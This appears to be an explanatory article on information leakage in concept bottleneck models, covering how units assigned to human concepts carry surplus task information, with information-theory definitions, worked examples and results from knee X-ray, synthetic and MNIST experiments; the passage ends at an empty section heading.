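# Information leakage in neural network units trained to represent one concept

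## What is an assigned unit, and what does it mean for it to leak?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through a series of layers. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what any inner number stands for. Some designers instead reserve a number for a property that people understand, such as "the wing is black" or "the X-ray shows a bone spur", and train the network so that this number predicts the property. The property is called a concept, and the number is the unit assigned to it. A birdwatcher or radiologist can then read the unit as the network's estimate of the concept and overwrite it when the estimate is wrong.

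At best, this kind of training ensures that the concept can be read from the unit, but the unit may also carry other information. For example, a unit for "black wing" might take slightly higher values for crows than for blackbirds, though both have black wings, and later layers might use that difference to identify the species. Researchers call this extra information leakage, and someone who sees only "black wing: yes" cannot detect it.

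### The concept bottleneck model

Much of the research on leakage concerns one architecture, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Systems that first predicted human-chosen attributes, and then a label from those attributes, already existed in 2009. They were not end-to-end neural networks, and neural networks trained directly from input to label soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an existing network to have exactly one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, over 80% of which work only with images.

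The survey uses a photograph of a living room as its example. The model's concept encoder g turns the photograph x into scores for a few concepts, say 0.6 for brightness and 0.8 for an indoor setting. Its task head f receives only these scores and outputs the kind of room, which is the task label y, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Suppose the encoder also scores "bed" at 0.8, although the room contains no bed, and the head outputs "bedroom". A user can set the bed unit to 0 and run the head again, which now outputs "living room". In an intervention such as this, someone replaces a unit's value with one that stands for the true concept, and the model recomputes its task prediction.

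Koh and colleagues used two real datasets. One has 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, labelled with ten graded clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the task is to grade the severity of arthritis. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Every training example needs labels for both the concepts c and the task y. After training, the model needs only the image.

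There are three ways to train the two parts. Joint training adjusts encoder and head together so as to minimise, summed over the training examples,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term is the task loss, which grows as the predicted label departs from the true one. The second is the sum of the concept losses, one for each concept j. The concept supervision weight, λ, sets how much the concept losses count relative to the task loss. As λ approaches 0, the concept losses stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the second scheme, sequential training, in which the developer first trains the encoder on the concept losses alone and then fits the head to the encoder's outputs. In independent training, the developer fits the head to the true concept values from the annotations, so the head doesn't receive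 the encoder's imperfect outputs until the model is in use.

The choice of training scheme affects accuracy, at least on the birds. Koh and colleagues' joint model (with λ = 0.01) misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, against 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent one and 17.5% for a network without concepts. Yet the three CBMs predicted the concepts about equally well, with errors between 3.1% and 3.4%. The joint and sequential models tied on the knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues say that joint training allows the model's version of the concepts to change to improve the task prediction. Explaining leakage largely means explaining what those changes are.

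### Hard, soft and logit units

A yes-or-no concept can reach the head in several forms. A hard unit passes on a 0 or a 1. A soft unit passes on a probability, so the head can distinguish 0.7 from 0.95 even though both mean "probably present". A logit unit passes on an unbounded score ℓ. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts this score to a probability, so logits of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, about 0.88 and about 0.98. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that the most predictive CBMs use soft concepts, and links their performance to the richer representation that soft concepts provide.

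Soft and logit units in principle hold the same information, because one can compute either from the other, but they behave differently in training. When Koh and colleagues connected the head of their joint bird model to probabilities instead of logits, at the same λ, the task error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squashing large scores makes optimisation harder.

How a user intervenes on a unit also depends on its form. For a hard or soft unit, the user sets the value to 0 or 1. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so for logit units Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the unit's values over the training data for "absent" and the 95th percentile for "present". On the knee X-rays, where the units are graded scores that a user can replace directly, correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity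 scale from 0 to 3.

The same ideas apply when the unit is a whole vector, as in some later designs, or belongs to a model other than a CBM. For example, a latent variable model compresses inputs into a short list of coordinates, and its developer can assign one of them to a labelled factor, such as the floor colour in computer-generated pictures of rooms. The developer can do this by adding a loss that ties the coordinate to the factor, or by rotating the coordinate system after training until one axis lines up with the factor. As with a unit in a CBM, the coordinate may also hold other information.

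### Entropy and mutual information

Researchers use information theory to measure "what else". An outcome of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, an outcome with a one in four chance has 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The entropy H(Y) of an uncertain quantity Y is its average surprise. For a fair coin, that is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails has 2, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. This is lower than for a fair coin because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

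Now suppose one learns the value of something else, U. The conditional entropy H(Y | U) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, averaged over the values of U. The mutual information is the drop:

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U)

The mutual information between U and Y is zero when they are independent and equals H(Y) when U determines Y. It is also symmetric, so knowing U reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about U.

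Mutual information depends on which values of U are distinct and how often each occurs, not on how far apart they are. Replacing the values 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.10 and 0.11 leaves it unchanged, while merging them into one value may lose information but cannot add any. Small variations in a unit's value can therefore carry as much information as large ones, although a head would need larger weights to use them.

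### Sufficient units and minimal units

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses two terms from statistics. A unit is sufficient for its concept if it contains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains only that information. The paper shows that minimising the usual concept loss amounts to maximising I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), the mutual information between unit j and concept j, so this loss trains each unit to be sufficient.

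Minimality is a separate condition, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0, which means that once the true value of the concept is known, the unit adds no information about the input X. No term in the joint loss pushes this quantity down, though several remedies, including one by Almudévar and colleagues, add such a term. They point out that a unit could, in the worst case, encode the entire input and still meet the requirement placed on it. A single number can do this because a real number has unlimited decimal places. The first could record whether the wing is black, and the rest could record anything at all.

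The concept loss does discourage surplus somewhat in a soft unit, as a side effect of pushing the values towards 0 and 1. If the unit is itself the predicted probability, and the input always makes the concept plain, a concept loss of exactly zero would force every value to 0 or 1, leaving no surplus. But trained networks do not reach exactly zero, and joint training can favour a small concept loss if that allows a lower task loss. This pressure against surplus also weakens as λ shrinks.

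### Two kinds of leakage

The observation that concept units hold more than their concepts goes back at least to 2021, when *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) credited it to work by Margeloiu and colleagues. More recent definitions sort the surplus by what it is about. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define leakage as information about other concepts or about the task, beyond what the true concepts carry. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, built a separate score for each of the two. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses the same distinction through inequalities. With Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for its unit, they are:

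- Concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The unit carries more information about the task label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j. The unit carries more information about another concept than the true concept does.

The right-hand sides account for the information that the true label itself carries about other concepts. Rooms with beds also tend to have pillows, so a perfectly accurate bed unit carries some information about pillows, and a great deal about whether the room is a bedroom. The true answer to "is there a bed?" carries this information too, so only what the unit carries beyond it counts as leakage.

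The exact comparison varies slightly between papers. The inequality above compares a unit with the true value of another concept, whereas the inter-concept score, as *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes it, compares the information two units carry about each other with the information their true concepts share. Both compare totals, so they can miss leakage in a unit that predicts its own concept poorly and has picked up other information in exchange. The minimality condition detects this leakage because it holds the concept fixed and checks what other information remains in the unit. It is also broader, since a unit that records the camera angle violates minimality even if the angle is irrelevant to the task and to every other concept.

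Leakage is a property of the trained units, unlike incompleteness, which is a property of the concept annotations. A concept set is incomplete when the input holds information about the task that the concepts lack (I(Y; X | C) > 0). If nobody annotated "scales", a model can't identify every reptile from "green" and "four-legged", however accurately it predicts them. Verghese and colleagues use a slightly looser criterion, H(Y | C) > 0, which is also met when the label is noisy and even the input could not determine it. Incompleteness encourages leakage because the units can carry the missing information to the head, but units can also leak when the concept set is complete.

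A small invented case shows this, and one can check it by hand. Let c₁ and c₂ be two concepts, each a fair coin and independent of the other, and let the task label y be 1 if at least one of them is 1. The two concepts together determine y, so the set is complete. Suppose the soft unit assigned to c₁ behaves as follows, with all four rows equally likely:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
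| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If we count values above 0.5 as "present", the unit predicts c₁ without error. Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy on held-out data to estimate how well units align with their concepts, and by that measure this unit aligns perfectly.

The label is 1 in three of the four rows, so its entropy H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Knowing the true c₁ determines y when c₁ = 1, but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when c₁ = 0, because y is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true concept provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the label. The unit provides all 0.811 bits, because a value of 0.1 means y = 0 and a value of 0.3 or 0.9 means y = 1. The extra 0.5 bits are concept-task leakage. They come entirely from the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, which reveals c₂ whenever c₁ is 0,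 so the unit also has inter-concept leakage.

A head attached to this unit could get every label right without using the unit for c₂. A stricter concept loss would not necessarily stop the leak. Lowering the 0.3 to 0.11 would remove most of the extra penalty on that row, but the unit would still supply 0.811 bits.

Rounding would remove the leak in this case. A hard version of the unit merges 0.1 and 0.3 into 0, leaving only c₁ and its 0.311 bits. But this works only because the unit makes no mistakes about its concept. A hard unit that sometimes errs can still leak if it errs more often for some labels than for others. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that hard concepts do leak, though less than soft ones.

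## Why do units leak when they are trained together with the task?

In joint training, leakage lowers the loss. Training adjusts the encoder as well as the head to reduce task errors, so it tends to keep extra information in a unit if that information improves the task prediction and leaves the concept prediction correct.

### How the task loss reaches a unit

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. That rate of change is the gradient. In a joint CBM, the gradient with respect to the value of unit j, written ĉⱼ, is a sum:

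∂L/∂ĉⱼ = ∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ + λ · ∂L_Cⱼ/∂ĉⱼ

The concept term, on the right, depends on the label for concept j and pushes the unit towards that label. The task term depends on the task label and on how heavily the head weights the unit. It pushes the unit towards whatever value would improve the task prediction for that example. The encoder receives the whole input, so it can often satisfy both terms. The unit ends up on the correct side of 0.5, and its exact value varies with the task label.

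*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* illustrates this with an animal classifier. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts can't separate them. But a jointly trained encoder can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the head can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. The concept predictions fit a little worse but the task predictions fit much better, so the total loss falls.

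An example with invented numbers shows how unequal this trade can be. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the encoder at first gives both concepts a probability of 0.95 for every photograph. The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions is cross-entropy, −ln of the probability assigned to the right answer. The total loss for the two concepts is then 2 × 0.0513 = 0.1026 per photograph. The task prediction is no better than chance, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.693.

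If the encoder instead gives cats 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail, and dogs the reverse, the concept loss rises to 0.1027. The fur value minus the tail value is then +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. If the head multiplies this difference by 200, it gets a score of 4 or −4, which gives the right animal a probability of 0.98 and a task loss of 0.018. With λ = 1, the total loss falls from 0.796 to 0.121. The change would still lower the total loss with λ = 6,000, and the concept accuracy is the same as before.

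Logit units can vary in this way with even less effect on the concept loss. When a concept is present, the concept loss is 0.0025 at a logit of 6 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8. The difference is about 0.002, or 0.00002 after multiplying by the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used in their bird experiments. The head can easily distinguish 6 from 8. Once the encoder is confident about a concept, the unit can therefore vary widely with almost no effect on the weighted concept loss.

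This also explains why concept accuracy is a poor warning sign of leakage. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues measured an average concept error of 0.543 for the joint model and 0.527 for the sequential one, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. Among the values of λ that kept concept accuracy high, they chose the one with the highest task accuracy. That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it favours leaky models, because surplus information that helps with the task raises task accuracy and barely affects concept accuracy.

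### A knee model with a single concept

If a unit carries only its concept, a model with one concept should predict the task about as well as that concept allows. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays. For each of the ten clinical concepts, they trained a joint, a sequential and an independent CBM, each with a single unit. They compared these with a concept oracle, which predicts arthritis severity from the concept's true value. They set λ to 1, as Koh and colleagues had for this task, and averaged over five training runs.

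The table gives the root mean square error on the severity scale from 0 to 3. The averages are calculated from the ten published values for each model.

| Model | One concept: lowest to highest error | One concept: average error | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

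The joint model beat the oracle on every concept, by between 0.11 and 0.36. A model that only estimated the concept could not do this, however accurate its estimates. The oracle is a trained network, so it might not be the best possible predictor, but with one graded concept it has little to learn beyond the average severity at each grade.

The joint model's error also hardly depended on which concept the unit was trained to represent. The tenth concept was one of the two least useful to the oracle, with an error of 0.80, yet the joint model trained on it had the lowest error of the one-unit joint models, 0.44. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained without any concepts had an error of 0.441. So a single unit that nominally estimated one weakly informative clinical sign supported predictions about as good as those of an unrestricted network. The one-unit joint models had an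 average error of 0.47, and using all ten units lowered it only to 0.42.

The independent model stayed close to the oracle, as expected, since its head learned from true concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential model as close to the oracle too, though its error was lower than the oracle's on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Its encoder receives no task gradients, so they cannot explain this smaller advantage.

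In the last column, the comparison no longer shows whether the joint model leaks. The ten true concepts together predict severity very well, with an error of 0.16, but the encoder can't read them that accurately from an X-ray, and the joint model does much worse than the oracle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts, or zero if it does not exceed it. A positive value is good evidence of leakage in a model whose head receives only the concept units. A value of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because the encoder's mistakes can lower accuracy more than the leaked information raises it.

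The test is also deliberately extreme. Nobody would deploy a knee model with one concept, and we can't infer from the size of the leak there how much a unit leaks when the model also uses nine others. An experiment with artificial data comes closer to showing this, because the researchers could add or remove one concept and measure what each unit held.

### Three coordinates and a missing concept

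*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes a dataset in which each example starts as three coordinates, x, y and z, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. (Here x and y are not the input and the task label.) The network receives only seven numbers calculated from the coordinates: sin(x) + x, cos(x) + x, the same two functions of y and of z, and x² + y² + z². The three concepts are whether x, y and z are positive, and the task is to decide whether at least two of them are.

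The researchers trained three joint CBMs on 2,000 examples and tested them on 1,000:

- The complete model has three units, one for each concept.
- The incomplete model has two units, for x and y. It has no unit for z and receives no labels for it.
- The free-unit model has units for x and y, and a free unit that the head can use but that no concept loss constrains. The hope was that it would take up z and leave the other two clean.

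They measured performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and an uninformative one has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that every positive example scores below every negative one, which is just as informative as an AUC of 1 because reversing the order gives a perfect ranking.

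The incomplete model reached a task AUC of 0.999. A separate network given the true concept values for x and y reached an AUC of only 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%.

Those two numbers are the best possible. In half of cases x and y have the same sign, and the answer is yes if both are positive and no if both are negative, whatever z is. In the other half their signs differ and the answer depends entirely on z, so a predictor without z can only guess. Its best accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

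The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, with ties counted as half. Suppose these three groups have high, low and middle scores, respectively. Half of the "yes" examples then have the high score and half the middle one, while half of the "no" examples have the middle score and half the low one. The "yes" example has the high score in ½ of the pairs, and it always scores higher than the "no" example. In another ¼, a middle-scoring "yes" is paired with a low-scoring "no" and again scores higher. In the last ¼, both have the middle score, and these ties add ⅛. The AUC is therefore ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 0.875.

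The paper's appendix gives the maximum accuracy as about 83%. This figure assumes that two of the three concepts supply two thirds of the necessary information and that a guess at the third is right half the time, which gives ⅔ + ⅓ × ½. But the missing concept decides the answer in half of all cases, not a third. Correcting this lowers the maximum and makes the evidence for leakage slightly stronger, since the incomplete model's accuracy was above 90% for every λ up to 0.1, the range in which its task AUC stayed above 0.98.

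The researchers then checked where the information about z was. For each unit, they measured how well its value alone predicted each of the three concepts. The concepts are independent, so a clean unit would score close to 1 on its own concept and close to 0.5 on the others. These are the results with λ = 0.1:

| Model | Unit | AUC for x > 0 | AUC for y > 0 | AUC for z > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
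| Complete | x | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Complete | y | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Complete | z | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete | x | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Incomplete | y | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Free-unit | x | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Free-unit | y | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Free-unit | free | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

In the incomplete model, the units for x and y each predict z with an AUC of about 0.75, which is close to the highest they could achieve. If the unit for x ranks its own concept perfectly, every example with positive x scores above every example with negative x, so the unit can sort examples by z only within each of those two groups. If we draw a random example with positive z and another with negative z, a quarter of the time the first has negative x and the second has positive x, so the unit ranks them in the wrong order. The best possible AUC for z is therefore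 0.75. The actual units ranked their own concepts slightly less than perfectly, which raises the limit a little, but they evidently sorted examples almost completely by z within each group.

Leakage in the complete model is more surprising, because its three concepts determine the task label and the head needs nothing else. Every unit still predicts the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65. This is probably because the task gradients push each unit towards the task label, which depends on all three concepts. The missing concept made leakage worse in the incomplete model, but it did not cause all of it. A unit that sorted examples first by its own concept and then by the task label would have an AUC of 0.625 for each of the other two concepts, which is close to the measured values.

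The free unit's AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4, and this large spread suggests that the unit carried information about z in many runs. If it had been uninformative in every run, all its AUCs would have been close to 0.5. No concept loss fixes the direction of a free unit, so it might rise with z in one training run and fall with z in the next. Two runs with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 would average to 0.5, although the unit carried a lot of information about z in both. The paper cites the AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 to conclude that the free unit did not consistently align with z, but averaging the absolute distance of each AUC from 0.5 would have shown whether the unit was informative.

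The rows for the x and y units are clearer. With a free unit available, their AUCs for z fell from about 0.75 to 0.68 and 0.69, slightly above the values in the complete model. So the free unit seems to have removed most of the extra leakage caused by the missing concept, but none of the leakage that also occurs in the complete model. The free unit also carried information about x and y in some runs. Other models with free units have the same problem, because nothing in the joint loss specifies which information each unit should hold.

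### Four causes

Each of these experiments changed one or two things. Parisini and colleagues tested four causes systematically, using their scores for concept-task and inter-concept leakage to compare models.

**Weak concept supervision.** The smaller λ is, the less training penalizes distorted concept predictions. If λ is low enough, the units stop representing their concepts properly. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee X-rays, the units became poorly aligned with the clinical concepts, and replacing them with the true values made the task predictions slightly worse. The same value did not harm the concept predictions on the bird images, so a low λ isn't necessarily a mistake.

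**Units can be more expressive than their labels.** Margeloiu and colleagues attributed their result to this mismatch, since each knee concept has only a few grades but its unit can take any value in between. Training on the task loss can use this extra capacity to encode other information that helps with the task. Vector units have more extra capacity than single-number units.

**Incomplete concept sets** are the best supported of the four causes. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 model classes that Parisini and colleagues tested, and the three-coordinate experiment shows how missing concepts cause leakage.

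Almudévar and colleagues tested CBMs on MPI3D, a set of images that vary in a few known factors. The task was to identify an object's shape, and they left a factor relevant to the task out of the concept set. A joint CBM identified the shape 99.9% of the time, almost as often as a network without concepts. Two variants that restrict what passes from the units to the head identified it 24.2% of the time. The concepts evidently carried little information about the shape, and nearly all of the joint model's accuracy depended on surplus information in the units.

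The units also leak information about factors outside the concept set. On MPI3D, once the true concepts were known, the joint CBM's units removed an estimated 28.1% of the uncertainty about the left-out factor that mattered to the task, and 7.4% of the uncertainty about one that didn't. This is what we would expect if the task loss drives leakage. But on a second dataset, the computer-generated rooms, the estimates were 18.1% for the relevant factors and 20.6% for an irrelevant one, so some of the leaked information doesn't help the task.

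Concept sets are also usually incomplete in practice, because annotating many concepts for every training example is expensive and designers can't always foresee which ones a task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers must therefore choose between limiting leakage and keeping accuracy, since the models that limit leakage lose the most accuracy as concepts are removed.

**The head can be too simple for the task.** Even a complete set of concepts helps only if the head can combine them correctly. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold, gets at least one of the four combinations of true values wrong, whatever weights it uses.

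The encoder is usually a deep network and can combine the concepts itself. Suppose it gives both units 0.05 when neither concept is present and 0.6 when both are. When only one is present, it gives that concept's unit 0.95 and the other unit 0.4. Every concept prediction is still on the correct side of 0.5. The two units sum to 0.1, 1.2 and 1.35 in these three cases, so a head that checks whether the sum exceeds 1.275 gets every label right. Each unit's value now also carries information about the other unit's concept.

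In 7 of 9 cases, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the head was too simple for the task. This evidence is less uniform than the evidence for incomplete concept sets, but an overly simple head is easier to fix. A developer who can't obtain more annotations can still add a layer to the head, although this makes it harder for people to read.

Units can also leak because the encoder's output is too simple. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a standard CBM predicts each concept separately, even when the concepts constrain one another. For example, an animal has fur or scales but not both. If a photograph is unclear, the encoder may give each a probability of 0.5, but two separate probabilities can't express that exactly one is right. A head can pick up such relationships during training if it learns from soft units, but not if it receives only separate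 yes-or-no predictions. Soft units can therefore carry useful information beyond their own concepts, even if no concept is missing.

### Why a larger λ does not bring leakage to zero

Since weak supervision is one of the causes, raising λ reduces leakage, and it works well against some kinds. In the example with the linear head, the encoder has to move several values a long way from 0 and 1. Compared with giving the correct answer 0.95 every time, that raises the average concept loss by about 0.46 per example, while the task loss can fall by at most 0.69. With λ = 2, this encoding would no longer lower the total loss. But the shift in the cat and dog example was so small that it lowered the total loss even with λ = 6,000.

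The reason small shifts survive is that they cost almost nothing near the minimum of the concept loss. Consider a graded concept with a squared-error loss, and suppose that the unit already has the best value for its concept. Shifting it by δ costs λδ². If the shift also lowers the task loss at a rate s, the net change is

λδ² − sδ

which is smallest at δ = s/(2λ). With s = 0.2, the best shift is 0.1 when λ = 1, 0.01 when λ = 10 and 0.001 when λ = 100. It keeps shrinking but reaches zero only if the task has no use for it (s = 0), and a tiny shift can carry as much information as a large one.

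In joint training, the head can also adapt. Suppose λ rises from 1 to 10 and the shift shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. If the head makes its weight on the shift ten times larger, the task prediction stays the same, while the penalty for the shift falls from 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 to 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. So if nothing limits the head's weights, a tenfold increase in λ can leave the leak intact and lower its penalty.

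Real training limits the use of very small shifts because developers often penalise large weights, training stops after a finite number of steps, and large weights amplify the unit's ordinary errors, which can hide the shift. These limits are why a higher λ helps in practice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports results for λ from 0.001 to 10 in the three-coordinate experiment. The incomplete model kept its implausibly high accuracy up to λ = 0.1, and at large values its accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network.

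That drop also discourages developers from using a large λ. When the concept set is incomplete, any accuracy beyond what the concepts support has to come from leakage, so a λ large enough to suppress the leakage also removes that accuracy. The researchers judged 0.1 to be generally the best compromise between concept accuracy and task accuracy, but at that value the units for x and y still carried information about z.

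Even an unlimited λ, which amounts to sequential training, would not prevent leakage. Training would no longer reward the units for encoding the task label, but they would still be graded scores calculated from the input. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) points out that such scores preserve some of the input's structure, which a head can learn to use.

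## Why do units leak even when they are trained without the task?

The one-unit sequential knee models slightly outperformed the concept oracle, even though their units received no task gradient. This is probably because a concept label takes only a few values, while a concept score varies smoothly with the input. The score therefore also carries information about where the input lies among the data.

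### Distance from the boundary

An encoder that separates "present" from "absent" has a decision boundary, which consists of the inputs to which it gives a probability of exactly 0.5. In the simplest case the encoder is linear, and the logit for an input x is ℓ = w · x + b. Dividing the logit by the length of w gives the signed distance from x to the boundary:

distance = ℓ / ‖w‖

So the logit is the distance multiplied by a constant, and the probability σ(ℓ) increases with the distance. The label depends only on which side of the boundary the input is on, but the unit's value also depends on how far the input is from the boundary. The last step of the encoder in a deep network is usually linear too, so the same relation usually holds in the space of features that the earlier layers compute, though not in raw pixel space.

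Suppose a unit is trained to predict whether a parcel weighs more than 4 kg, and its logit is 2 × (weight − 4). A 5 kg parcel gets a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and a 7 kg parcel gets a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998. If the task is to find parcels over 6 kg, the true concept label can't separate these two parcels, because it is "yes" for both. But a head that checks whether the unit's probability exceeds 0.982 gets every parcel right, even though the unit was never trained to detect 6 kg.

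One unit gives the input's position along a single direction, perpendicular to the unit's boundary. Units with other boundaries give its position along other directions, much as the distances to two walls fix a chair's position in a room. With enough units, a head can locate the input quite precisely.

Better concept training does not stop units from leaking. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the unit's output equals the probability of the concept given the input. If some inputs are ambiguous, that probability varies between inputs, even for a perfect encoder. If no inputs are ambiguous, small differences in the unit's output still remain, because trained networks never reach a concept loss of exactly zero.

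### Even digits, without fours or fives

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experiment used equal numbers of odd and even digits, with no 4s or 5s. The task was to decide whether a digit is even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both concept labels were "no" for every image in training and testing. A head given the true concepts could only guess, and would be right 50% of the time. With soft units and sequential training, the head was right 69% of the time.

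To find out where the information came from, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. An image's position along the main direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" unit and −0.67 with the "is a 5" unit. That position alone predicted with 86% accuracy whether a digit was even. So each unit roughly encoded an image's position along this direction, and the head used that information.

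The 86% also shows that this task was unusually prone to leakage, because the odd and even digits selected happened to differ along the direction of greatest variation. Two units would probably carry less information about a label that depended on finer details.

The distance explanation fits this experiment only loosely. The encoder was trained without any fours, so it can't have learned the boundary between fours and other digits. Its outputs should all have been close to 0, and the head used whatever variation remained after training. The result therefore shows more generally that a graded output can vary with the input even when the label never varies.

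### Two features and three concepts

The paper's appendix has an example with only two input features, so the researchers could plot what the encoder did. Each point belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points in each. About 60% of the points have a positive task label, and the task boundary cuts across the concepts. The researchers again used sequential training and compared several inputs to the task predictor:

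| Input to the task predictor | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Units with sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Units with linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with linear outputs identified the right concept for only 87.0% of the test points, yet its units were far more useful for the task than the true concepts. Exactly one concept applies to each point, so the three labels always add up to 1, and the three outputs very nearly do too. This leaves two values that can vary freely, and the original data had two features. The encoder had done little more than give each point new coordinates, since in the plots the points kept almost the same arrangement as in the original data and the task boundary was only slightly bent.

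A sigmoid compresses large and small values, which distorts the arrangement more and makes the boundary harder to learn. This lowered the accuracy by 6.4 points with the same concepts and data. The 74.5% shows that the three concepts leave a substantial part of the task unexplained, although comparing only the 95.9% with the 99.3% might suggest that they explain nearly all of it.

### Random concepts, soft and hard

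The researchers also tried concepts with no meaning. They took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to find the even ones. To create a concept, they multiplied each of an image's 784 pixel values by a random coefficient between 0 and 1 and added up the results. The concept was true if the sum fell below a random threshold.

The soft version was a sequential CBM trained on these labels. For the hard version, they trained a head on the labels themselves. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

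| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%.

The hard column uses the true concept values, so no unit in it leaks in the strict sense. The difference between the columns is due to leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. Even in the hard column, a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no rules together predicted the label with 78% accuracy, and a user could easily mistake this for a sign that the rules are related to even numbers.

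Making units hard limits the information in each one, but a set of them can still carry a lot. A set of k yes-or-no values can take 2ᵏ combinations, so eight are enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. The effect of hard units therefore depends on how many there are. Lockhart and colleagues built small artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. A CBM with soft units still predicted the label accurately, while hard units reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

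The hard column barely rises between 50 and 100 concepts, probably because of how the researchers generated the rules. All the coefficients were positive, so each sum depended mainly on how much ink the image contained. The concepts were therefore roughly thresholds on the same quantity, and fifty more of them add little information. More varied rules would probably have carried more, so 78% is not a ceiling for hard units.

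### Concept scores from vision-language models

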